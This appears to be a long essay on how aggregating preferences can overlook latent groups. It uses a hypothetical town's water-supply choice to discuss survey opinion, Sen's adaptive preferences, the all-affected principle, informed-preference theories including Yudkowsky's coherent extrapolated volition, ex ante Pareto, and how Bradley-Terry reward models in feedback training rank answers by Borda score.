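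People sometimes give opinions about things that don't exist, which vague wording cannot explain. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

These studies show how an official could record a preference where there is none. Mira's case is worse in one respect, because she would pass the usual checks. She would choose A this year and again in two years, and she would truthfully say that she had an opinion.

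A computer that learned from her choices would have the same difficulty. Machine-learning researchers often assume that choices are noisy signs of utility. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, the probability that a person picks option c is proportional to

exp(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, much as many of Converse's respondents seemed to. If β is 1 and the supplies are worth 10 and 8, she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent. A program that recorded enough of these choices could work backwards to the difference of 2. It would arrive at the same figure for Mira, although the real difference for her is 48 in the other direction. Collecting more of her choices would only make the wrong figure more precise.

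Nobody can tell from a woman's choices alone whether she doesn't know that the water will make her ill or knows and doesn't mind. Expected utility depends on beliefs as well as aims, so the program could do better if it had a record of what she believes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more drastic result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even a learning system that favours simple explanations of behaviour can't rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

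They also complain that AI developers treat judgments about one standard as if they were preferences about everything that matters. If the council asks which supply tastes better, all hundred carriers will say A, and would still say so after reading the laboratory's letter. Their answers are correct, but the council would be wrong to use them to decide which supply to pipe into people's homes.

### People who expect little

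The means-and-ends argument assumes that people want good things for themselves, even if they are mistaken about how to get them. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) discusses people for whom that assumption may be false. Observers of rural India had often reported that a typical woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare made no sense in such a society.

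Sen thinks this is a serious mistake. Perceptions differ within a village, and they can change quickly when women take paid work or enter politics. Hunger and disease are bad for a woman whether or not she is inclined to answer questions about them. If she puts her family first out of duty, that shows what she aims for but doesn't show how well her own life is going. Sen adds that deprived people often trim their desires to what seems possible, because it spares them disappointment. They may therefore appear contented in any measure based on happiness or satisfied desires.

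He could point to a great deal of harm that such measures would miss. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men when he wrote, and developing countries had 97. With Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women. The gap reflected differences in food and medical care, and it had grown in India since 1901.

The people concerned may also report less illness than they have. Sen elsewhere cited a survey taken in Bengal after the 1943 famine, in which widowers complained of poor health much more often than widows did. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their own health with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated how common high blood pressure and lung disease were. *Do people with different sociodemographic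 backgrounds value their health differently?* describes how wealthier Indians report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates are higher among the poor. This may be partly because people who have seldom seen a doctor have fewer diagnoses to report.

Self-reports can still be useful. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review in which people's ratings of their own health usually improved predictions of who would die. A person may notice symptoms before a doctor can name the disease. Some carriers might report feeling unwell years before anyone discovered the variant, and an official who collected such answers could learn something that no question about water would reveal.

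Counting deaths can also mislead. One survey of the Bengal famine reported that more men than women had died. It had asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives were dead. Sen points out that women were probably overrepresented among the recipients, and that a woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, since she has a husband. More complete figures showed that the famine had killed men and women in about the usual proportions.

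Low expectations can also make people worse off. Sen treats the division of food and work in a household as a bargain, and argues that a person who values her own well-being less will tend to get less out of it. He cites Maria Mies's study of women in Narsapur, in southern India, who made lace at home for export. Each woman knew about the lace, her hours and her pay. But the women accepted the common view that lacemaking was a spare-time activity and not real work, so they did not see what they were owed and could not bargain for a fair wage.

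### Counting interests instead of wants

One response to such cases is to aggregate people's interests instead of their preferences. The political theorist Steven Lukes defended a similar move in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), which argues that one way to exercise power over people is to keep them from wanting what would be good for them. He drew on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago began to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Crenson thought Gary was slower partly because it depended on U.S. Steel, which hardly had to say anything to keep the subject off the agenda. Lukes thought it safe to assume that, other things being equal, people would rather not be poisoned, even if they never say so.

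Joel Feinberg gave a fuller account of interests in *Harm to Others* (1984). He identified welfare interests, such as health and freedom from severe pain, which people need to pursue almost any other aim. This helps to answer Geiger, who thought that interests were subjective. An official needs no view about the best life to conclude that a slow illness will interfere with whatever life Mira has chosen.

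For most carriers it makes no difference whether the function counts this interest or their preference for staying well, because both favour supply B. The choice matters for the people Sen describes, who may no longer have a strong preference for their own health. Counting only preferences would give their health less weight and so benefit whoever taught them to expect little.

Critics call this paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good and without their consent. Rulers have often claimed to know what their subjects needed, and a theory in which people can be wrong about their own interests seems to support such claims. A well-known reply comes from *On Liberty*, where John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because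 the man does not want to fall into the river. Mill added that if the danger is uncertain, the passer-by should only warn him. The carriers are like this man, except that nobody else in the town knows about the danger either.

The charge of paternalism also assumes that somebody is overriding a choice. An official who puts −40 into a calculation has not forced anyone to do anything. The council has to pick one supply for the whole town, so it cannot let each resident choose her own public water. The charge would better fit a ban on bottling water from the old source after everyone knew the facts.

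Sen has a different worry, that reformers may come to see deprived women as "patients" rather than as "agents" who can change their own situation. He distinguishes a person's well-being from her success in pursuing her aims, including aims that are not about herself. Suppose a carrier called Tess reads the laboratory's letter and believes it, but still votes for A because the spring that feeds A is sacred to her family. Her considered preference is for A even though her interest in health favours B.

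| Person | Preference she would record | Her welfare | Her preference, all things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira, who has had no letter | A | B | B, if her ends decide it |
| Tess, who has read the letter | A | B | A |
| A night worker whom nobody has asked | None on record | Silence at noon | Silence at noon |

A council that looked only at recorded preferences, or only at welfare, would treat Mira and Tess alike. But if the council chose A because of their votes, Mira would have a complaint that Tess would not, though Tess might reasonably be asked to consider the other carriers. People disagree about how much weight Tess's health should have in the sum if she is willing to give it up, and they can't settle this with the mathematics of aggregation.

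Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not build the sum at all. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit the system's role, and they think everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. The carriers could not raise the variant in such a negotiation, but they could agree with everyone else that a public water supply must not make people ill. That rule would apply to them even if nobody knew they existed. Using the preferences people would have if they knew more is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.

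### Who has to be counted

Before preferences or interests can be summed, someone must decide whose to count. One answer from political theory is the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray state as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The principle does not mention groups or what people know about themselves. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* applies it to constituencies "existing or latent" and bases membership on how a decision affects people's essential interests in developing and governing themselves.

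It is less clear what "affected" means. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether every interest counts or only the important ones, and whether a person must be actually, probably or merely possibly affected. The last question matters in the town, where a hundred people fall ill if the council chooses A, but the variant makes no difference to anybody if it chooses B. Who is actually affected by the variant depends on the decision, so the council cannot list those people before it decides.

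Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that if the list of voters has to be settled before the vote, it must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this expansive reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to draw the right boundaries around a group of decision-makers. That problem is serious for someone designing a parliament, but less so for an aggregate utility function, which can include a term for a person on another continent without giving her a vote. If the decision makes no difference to her, her term is the same for every option and doesn't affect the comparison.

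People who do not yet exist, such as carriers born after the council has decided, are a harder case because they cannot be aware of anything now. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, defends the all affected principle as natural for anybody who sees democracy as a way of aggregating interests. He also argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so leaving them out of our decisions does not violate the principle. Someone who thinks that a poisoned spring would wrong the carriers of the next century will find this argument hard to accept.

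The principle works better as a rule about whose interests to count than as a rule about who should vote. The carriers already have votes as residents of the town, and they would use them to support the water that harms them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* also points out that if the right to take part rests on having interests at stake, it isn't obvious that everyone's right should be equal. The council might therefore give each resident as many votes as she has units at stake, which is 48 for each carrier and 2 for everyone else. The carriers would win by 4,800 to 1,800 if they were fully informed, but if they still knew nothing about the variant, they would add their 4,800 votes to the 1,800 for A.

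## What people would want if they knew

A carrier votes for supply A because she lacks a fact, but an aggregate utility function could instead use the preference she would have if she knew it. The idea goes back at least to 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. In the town, however, what people would want depends on how much we imagine them knowing.

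### True preferences and ideal advisers

Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people express from their "true preferences", which he defined in 1982 as those a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in the right state of mind for a rational choice. The LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* illustrates the need for such a definition with the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks the bleach in it is water.

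If the rankings in Harsanyi's theorem are true preferences, each carrier's term for A is −40, just as it is if they concern well-being.

Extra knowledge can also remove wants that a person has good reason to have. Mira would benefit from a test for the variant, but a fully informed Mira would already know the result and wouldn't want the test. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser. In a passage quoted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, an ordinary person A becomes A+, who has full information and vivid knowledge of himself, and we ask A+ "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want". A fully informed Mira would want the actual Mira to want the test.

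Asking what people would want if they reasoned more carefully is riskier than asking what they would want if they knew more facts. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2015) criticises economists who treat departures from standard rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Someone who takes cake when it is at eye level and fruit when it isn't may have no consistent ranking of cake and fruit to recover. Mira is an easier case because she reasons well from what she knows. An official can correct her one mistaken belief about the water without a theory of how she would think if she were more rational.

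### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on a more ambitious kind of informed preference. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. The AI would model each person's mind, change the model in certain ways, and work out what the person would then want.

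Yudkowsky proposes that the AI make four changes to its model of a person. It adds knowledge she lacks, gives her more time and ability to think, and takes account of the person she wishes she were. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow hatred and would later be horrified at himself, his volition does not include killing Steve. Finally, the AI models people growing up together, because other people's influence is a predictable part of their future.

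Yudkowsky has three terms, which he admits are ad hoc, for ways the results can fall short. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. The AI would act only where it found coherence. If nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction but people would still differ about pizza toppings, it should prevent extinction and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

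Yudkowsky allows that the AI might find no coherence anywhere, and writes that one possible answer is "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want' in this sense". Lemieux thinks he can conclude this from the meaning of "we", whereas Yudkowsky would have to run the procedure to find out. Yudkowsky also describes the procedure as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

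The designers also have to decide whose minds the AI models. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, starts with all living humans, including very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because living people's extrapolated wishes could bring them in later, and partly because animals and the dead won't withdraw political support if the designers ignore them. An uncontacted tribe won't withdraw support either, but the main reason given for including it is that ignoring powerless people who will have to live in the resulting world would be acting like a jerk. A commenter replies that other choices seem just as natural, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting future generations.

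People can be on this list without knowing that they form a group or that they have anything at stake. The AI would reach the carriers one at a time. It would start from Mira's wish to stay well, add what it knew about the substance, and conclude that she would want supply B, even if she had never heard of the substance. In another version of Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is, but he still wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. Arbital has an example even closer to the town, in which somebody asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous.

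However, the AI can add only facts it has. If it had not discovered the variant, it could extrapolate all thousand residents and find perfect agreement on A. It could also miss the carriers by working from too rough a model, such as one built from the crude population statistics that Yudkowsky suggests might be enough for emergency measures. A model based on twenty randomly chosen residents would include no carriers about 12 percent of the time, and many latent groups are much smaller than a tenth of the population.

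Once the AI had found the carriers, it would still have to weigh their wishes against everyone else's. Yudkowsky writes that coherence is not simply a majority vote, and that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60 percent. He also wants the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Both rules favour the carriers, who are 10 percent of the town and have 48 units each at stake, although the other residents' preference for A is not muddled. Elsewhere in the document, he tells a questioner that his procedure does turn a matter of rights into a majority vote, and accepts that an extrapolated 80 percent might disenfranchise the remaining 20. As in Cederborg's argument, the result depends on a rule that somebody has to choose.

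### What "if they knew" leaves open

Suppose a laboratory announces that one in ten of the town's residents carries the variant, but doesn't yet know which ones. It later tests everyone and publishes the results.

| What the residents know | The 900 without the variant | The 100 carriers | Majority rule | Sum of utilities as the residents see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the variant | Prefer A, 10 to 8 | Prefer A, 10 to 8 | A, by 1,000 to 0 | A, by 10,000 to 8,000 |
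| One in ten is a carrier, but not who | Prefer B, 8 to 5 | Prefer B, 8 to 5 | B, by 1,000 to 0 | B, by 8,000 to 5,000 |
| Who the carriers are | Prefer A, 10 to 8 | Prefer B, 8 to −40 | A, by 900 to 100 | B, by 8,000 to 5,000 |

After the announcement, each resident thinks she has a 10 percent chance of being a carrier. Supply A is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5 to her, so everyone prefers B. After the tests, 900 people know that A is safe for them and prefer it again.

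The result under majority rule therefore changes twice, but the sum of utilities changes only once. As long as the residents' probabilities match the true share of carriers, a thousand expected utilities of 5 add up to 5,000, the same total as 900 utilities of 10 and 100 of -40. Testing tells people how the harm is distributed without changing the total.

In both of the lower rows, the residents know more than they do now. Harsanyi's definition of true preferences requires all the relevant facts, so it fits the bottom row. But in 1953 he had also proposed judging a society as if one had an equal chance of being anyone in it, which is roughly the position of the residents in the middle row. Anyone who proposes to give the town what it would want if it knew about the variant should say which row they mean, because under majority rule a hundred people fall ill in one case and not in the other.

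The carriers would do better if the vote took place before the test results came out, so informing people may not be enough to protect them. The results would help the carriers decide to buy bottled water, but the other residents would no longer have a reason to care about the public supply.

The bottom row assumes that people care only about their own water, which is less likely than it sounds. Suppose a resident without the variant values a unit of anybody else's well-being at a fraction k of her own. If A is chosen, she gains 2 units, the other 899 residents like her gain 1,798 in total, and the carriers lose 4,800. Her overall gain is 2 + k(1,798 − 4,800) = 2 − 3,002k, which is negative if k is more than about 1/1,500, so even very slight concern for her neighbours would lead her to vote for B. Yudkowsky's extrapolation would take such concern into account if the residents had it or wished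 they had it, whereas a procedure that added facts about each person's own health would not.

### Agreement that rests on a mistake

In the top row, the whole town agrees on A. The *ex ante* ("beforehand") Pareto principle applies Arrow's Pareto condition to choices under uncertainty. Under this principle, society should prefer an option that offers every person a better prospect than the alternative. Economists often judge a person's prospects by her preferences, and in that form the principle requires the council to choose A.

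The philosopher John Broome called the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid", in a passage reproduced on the web page *Pareto principle*. He thought it reasonable to connect what people prefer with what should happen, as democracy does, or to connect what is good for each person with what is good overall. The Pareto principle mixes the two by going from what people prefer to what is good overall. The top row shows the danger of this, because a council with a duty to obey the residents may have to give them A, but their agreement does not make A good for them.

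Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, raises a different objection, which applies even to people who have thought carefully about their preferences. He imagines a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a richer and more modern neighbour. Some of its people want a bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. Mongin calls this agreement for opposite reasons spurious unanimity. The obituary article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

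Suppose the first group puts the chance that the old ways will disappear at 80 percent, and values their disappearance at 1 and their survival at 0. The second group puts the chance at 20 percent and has the opposite values. Each group gives the bridge an expected utility of 0.8. If an observer instead averages the two probabilities and the two sets of values, the bridge is worth 0.5, the same as a project with the opposite effects. The case for the bridge came entirely from combining each group's values with its own probability estimate.

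Mongin argues that an observer who relies only on people's preferences and their reasons has no basis for a decision when those reasons conflict. He extends this to a case without uncertainty, where everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Each group wants a different one of these effects enough to put up with the other. This version is weaker because nobody is mistaken about what will happen, and both groups will still be glad of the bridge after it opens. It looks more like an ordinary compromise than a false agreement.

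The town's residents all choose A for the same reason, that it is slightly nicer, so their agreement is not spurious in Mongin's sense. Mongin considers a restricted principle that would bind society only when people agree on the relevant probabilities and utilities as well as on the choice. The town would pass that test and still choose A. But Mongin rejects the restricted principle too, and his argument against it is more relevant to latent groups.

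An urn holds nine black balls for every white one. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white says odd, because the other person probably drew black. If both say odd, both drew white, so the total is two and their unanimous answer is wrong, even though each reasoned correctly. If they heard each other's answers, they would both change their minds.

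Latent groups can be in the same position. Suppose supply A gives the carriers a rash that one person in a hundred gets anyway. In a town of a thousand, each carrier can reasonably assume she is one of the ten people who would normally have the rash. An official who counts more than a hundred rashes will suspect the water. The carriers don't know their stake because they don't know about one another, and the official can learn something from their reports that none of them believes. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, she should follow their shared opinion, but she would do better to add up the evidence behind it.

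### Deciding as one would with full information

An official who knows the share of carriers but not their names faces a harder version of the problem. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) discusses a real example. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms of screening slightly outweighed the expected benefits. The women in this age group who had undetected cancers were a latent group unaware of its stake in screening, which would have helped them a great deal.

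Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give one boy full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment worth 0.65, with each boy equally likely to get full sight. The second medicine has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825 for each boy, so it is better under ex ante Pareto.

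Teresa, however, gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. She would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, and also if she knew it would be Adam. Because she knows that she would choose it with full information, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, even though she doesn't know who will be unlucky. Their principle doesn't apply if Adam is the only patient, because Teresa's choice would then depend on what she learned.

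With a hundred carriers, everybody who knows the share already wants B, so the dispute doesn't arise. It arises if there are only thirty. Each resident then has a 3 percent chance of being a carrier, so A is worth 10 − 50 × 0.03 = 8.5 to her, and all thousand prefer A to B even though they know it will make thirty of them ill. Ex ante Pareto therefore requires A, and A also has the higher sum, 8,500 to 8,000. A council that counts units below zero three times would choose B, because it would value A at 9,700 − 3,600 = 6,100 whichever thirty people turned out to be carriers.

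There is a good case for ex ante Pareto here. If the council chooses B, every resident can complain that it has lowered her expected well-being to protect somebody who may well be her, when she would rather take the risk. On the available evidence, the council can't name anyone whose prospects it has improved. A town that made many such decisions, with different people losing each time, would probably leave nearly everyone better off by following the principle. But a carrier in this town would need to gain from 24 similar decisions to make up for one loss of 48 units, and the same people might lose repeatedly if the variant made them sensitive to other substances.

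Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer the complaint by questioning the value of a resident's consent when it depends on her not knowing her own situation. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she could not justify her choice to him by saying that his guardian, who didn't know, had thought it a fair gamble. If she didn't know but could easily find out, she ought to. They also doubt that overriding adults' uninformed wishes threatens their autonomy, as long as the decision was never theirs to make. This reply fits a stranger with medicine to give away better than it fits a town council, whose authority comes from the residents. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a decision-maker acting as each person's agent may have good reason to do what everyone prefers. They regard the members of the Task Force as partly agents of individual women and partly officials responsible for a fair distribution of health.

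Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that equal chances may make an unequal result less unfair, and they show that their principle can account for this by including the chances in the description of the outcome. But they note that a real chance may count for more than one that exists only in people's estimates. Supply A might be defended on the ground that everyone had an equal chance of avoiding the illness, but those chances seem equal only because of ignorance. The carriers were born with the variant, so they never had a real chance of drinking from A safely.

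It isn't clear that A improves everyone's prospects. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. Mira's prospect under A is 8.5, but the prospect for the youngest carrier in town is −40, and Mira may be that carrier. On the paper's supervaluationist reading, an option is better for everyone only if it is better under every way of picking people out. A fails that test, so the principle doesn't require it.

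The alternative reading, on which one way of picking people out is enough, goes too far. If the residents draw numbered tickets and nobody looks at them, the expected utility for each ticket's holder is the town's average, so the option with the higher total is better for every ticket-holder. The principle then amounts to a form of utilitarianism, as the paper argues. The supervaluationist reading is a good way to save ex ante Pareto, but the saved principle gives little guidance about latent groups, because the description "a person whom this option will harm" is nearly always available.

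A prioritarian could also try to keep the usual principle by giving extra weight to people with poor prospects rather than poor results. The forum post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* defends views of this type. With thirty unidentified carriers, everyone's prospect is 8.5 under A and 8 under B, so the council chooses A. If it then opened an envelope with the test results, it would see thirty people at −40 and switch to B. Before opening the envelope, the council would therefore have to believe A was the right choice while knowing it would reject A whatever names were inside.

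Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle can also work against the carriers if the council believes in majority rule. In the town with a hundred carriers, everybody knows the share and wants B. Whoever the carriers turn out to be, a vote after the tests will favour A by 900 to 100. A council that regards that vote as the right answer, and decides as it would with full information, must impose A on a thousand people who all want B. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could reply that their principle applies only when one would *rightly* make the same choice in every case, and that the later vote does not give the right answer. That seems correct, but then the council can't learn from full information which rule to use.

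### The order in which people learn

If what people would want depends on the order in which they learn things, there may be no single answer to what they would want if they knew. This is less of a problem for plain facts, because someone who updates correctly reaches the same probabilities whether she reads the laboratory's letter before or after the report on how B tastes. But people also respond to arguments, experiences and each other, and the effects of these can depend on which came first.

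In the two-stage announcement, for example, all thousand residents would be willing to sign a binding agreement to use supply B after they learned the share but before the laboratory published the names. If the laboratory published the names straight away, 900 of them would have no selfish reason to sign. Everyone ends up knowing the same facts in both sequences, but the town makes the agreement in only one of them. A procedure that modelled people living together while they learned would have to include that agreement, so its designers could determine which supply the town uses by choosing which news to release first.

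Yudkowsky would treat the disagreement between sequences as spread. He would have the AI run the extrapolation in more than one way, act where the results mostly agree, and leave options open where they don't. This is enough for Mira's wish to avoid a slow illness, which would survive almost any order of lessons. It doesn't settle the town's choice, because the residents disagree about the water in one sequence and have an agreement in the other. The AI might still rule out A because Yudkowsky sets a lower threshold for preventing harm, but that threshold is a judgment about how to treat uncertain results, and it doesn't initially come from the residents' extrapolated wishes.

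### Advisers without a single standpoint

Railton's adviser is supposed to know what every possible life would be like and then compare them. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one person may be able to do this. crazy88 sets out four of his objections:

- A person's outlook changes over the years, so she has a different ideal adviser at each age, and they may disagree.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, but living one may spoil a person's judgment of another. The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but remembering a life in this way may be quite unlike living it.
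- The whole process might drive the adviser mad.
- Having known near-perfection, the adviser might look back at the ordinary person as we would look at ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati, who named ideal adviser theories, raised similar doubts about whether all this information could fit into one person's point of view.

One reply is to drop the single adviser. In a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and trade like members of a parliament. No member has to remember every life, but the post concedes that none could compare them all either. It also concedes that a randomly chosen parliament might contain many people driven mad by their experiences, and that the objection about being better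 off dead still has much of its force. On the Arbital page, a commenter suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire herself with enough time, in which case the adviser would think her misinformed but not hopeless.

The parliament also recreates, within one person, the problem of combining preferences, so it would make a poor *definition* of what is good for her. crazy88's better point is that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for her. Hard cases, such as whether somebody should have been a monk or a sailor, may have no answer, but that doesn't make the easy cases doubtful. Every member of Mira's parliament, including those who had never been ill, would presumably vote against being poisoned.

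### Loyalties that come with membership

Information about a latent group is unusual because it can change what people care about. A carrier who receives her test result learns something about her body and also that she is one of a hundred carriers. She may meet the others, and a year later they may have influenced what she wants as much as the test result did.

Suppose the council discovers a third option, which is to keep supply A and give each carrier a yearly injection that makes the water harmless to her. A carrier who has read her letter but never met another carrier doesn't much mind the injection, so this option is worth 9 to her. The total is 9,000 + 900 = 9,900, above the 8,000 for B. Now suppose the carriers form a society. After a year of meetings, they see the injections as a way of altering them to suit everyone else's taste in water, and the option is worth −15 to each of them.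 The total falls to 9,000 − 1,500 = 7,500, which is below the total for B, although no medical fact has changed. An aggregate function that uses informed preferences must use either those the carriers had before they met or those they would have afterwards.

Using the earlier preferences would prevent anyone from changing the result by organising, or by choosing which people an AI simulates together. But it would also discard what people can learn only from each other. If the lacemakers in Narsapur had met and come to see their lacemaking as real work, it would be odd to call this a new loyalty that a fair calculation should ignore.

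Using the later preferences has the opposite fault. Groups can teach their members to feel insulted as well as to notice insults, and an outsider may not be able to tell which has happened. Yudkowsky seems at first to favor the later preferences, because his extrapolation has people growing up together, partly to include the social forces that make them kinder. But he also gives the best way to limit their use. Before the AI works out what Fred's extrapolated self wants, it should check whether Fred would want a given desire to count. The extrapolation has to start from the present person and take only steps that this person, or a version of them they have already accepted, would endorse.

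For the carriers, this means describing the society to each of them before she joins, including how it is likely to change her view of injections, and asking whether she would trust the judgment of the person she would become. A lacemaker could readily say yes, because the meetings would correct a mistake about what she was owed, but a carrier might say that a year of meetings would only make her touchy. Yudkowsky's rule that distant selves should find it easier to forbid than to command would give the society's objection some extra weight, because the society is objecting to something the council wants to do to the society's members.

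The carriers may give different answers. If m of them accept the change, the injections are worth 9,000 + 9(100 − m) − 15m = 9,900 − 24m, so B wins only if at least eighty accept it. Before the laboratory wrote to them, all hundred had the same interest in safe water and would have chosen the same supply if they had known. Any disagreement about the change would arise only after they learned that they were a group.

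## What AI training on human feedback records about unrecognised groups

Developers of language models usually use the answers that annotators pick now, rather than asking what people would want after a year of meetings, or even after a letter from a laboratory. Annotators who work separately can still belong to latent groups. Whether the finished model reflects such a group depends on how developers combine the annotators' picks into one set of scores.

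### From picks to scores

Suppose the council trains a language model to answer questions about the town, and all thousand residents act as annotators. One question is when the fire station should test its siren. A resident sees two answers, say noon and six in the evening, and picks the one she prefers. The developers then assume that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of somebody picking one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

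P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Halpern and colleagues describe as widely used in their 2026 survey. It has the same form as the model of noisy choices that a program could use to estimate Mira's utilities, but with scores instead of utilities.

To find the scores, developers add up a penalty for every recorded pick:

log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

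The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The total penalty is lowest when the scores make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A neural network calculates the scores from the text, so it can also score answers nobody has compared.

If 900 residents pick noon and the 100 night workers pick the evening, widening the gap between the two scores lowers the penalty on 900 picks and raises it on 100. The two effects balance at a gap of about 2.2, where the predicted chance of picking noon is 90 percent. The night workers' picks therefore affect the scores, although nobody told the developers that these workers exist.

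That trace may be lost in the last step, when developers train the language model to favour high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of noon over evening by exp(β × 2.2), where β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. If the model originally gave both answers equally often, it now gives the evening answer one time in ten when β is 1 and one time in 730 when β is 3.

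According to the survey, many prominent projects replace the annotators' picks on each question with the majority's pick before training. The data would then record that the town prefers noon, and the night workers would have no effect on the scores.

### What the scores rank by

With more than two answers, the Bradley-Terry scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer picked at random. Suppose the residents also consider Sunday morning. The 900 daytime residents rank noon first, evening second and Sunday last, and the night workers rank evening first, Sunday second and noon last.

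| Answer | Preferred to noon by | Preferred to evening by | Preferred to Sunday by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | – | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Evening | 10% | – | 100% | 55% |
| Sunday | 10% | 0% | – | 5% |

The survey gives a short proof that the learned scores rank the answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average rate of winning against its rivals. When the total penalty is at its lowest, each answer's predicted average rate of winning must equal its actual one, because otherwise a small change in its learned score would reduce the penalty. Since the predicted rate rises with the learned score, an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher learned score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had found the underlying equation by 1929, while working on tournament results.

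The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each answer have any score. A real reward model calculates every score with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. The survey describes another proof that such a model can rank one answer below a second even if every annotator prefers the first.

Even in the ideal case, the Borda rule treats small groups rather arbitrarily. Suppose the language model has written nine slightly different versions of the Sunday answer, and residents feel the same about all nine. Noon still scores 90 percent, because 90 percent of residents prefer it to each of the other answers. Only 10 percent prefer evening to noon, but all of them prefer evening to each Sunday version, so evening's Borda score is (10 + 9 × 100) / 10 = 91 percent, and it moves into first place. The night workers get the answer they prefer because the model wrote redundant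 paraphrases, and a different set of paraphrases could as easily have hurt them. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, though someone has to decide what counts as close.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already applied the Borda result to training on human feedback. They studied what they call hidden context, meaning any information that affects people's picks but does not reach the reward model. In the siren example, working at night is hidden context. The day of the week, an annotator's passing mistake, or the instructions she was following can also be hidden context.

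One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Developers who train the chatbot on the responses its users prefer will teach it to mention the grant less often. Most students will then have a little less to read, but some of the others may lose their chance of going to college.

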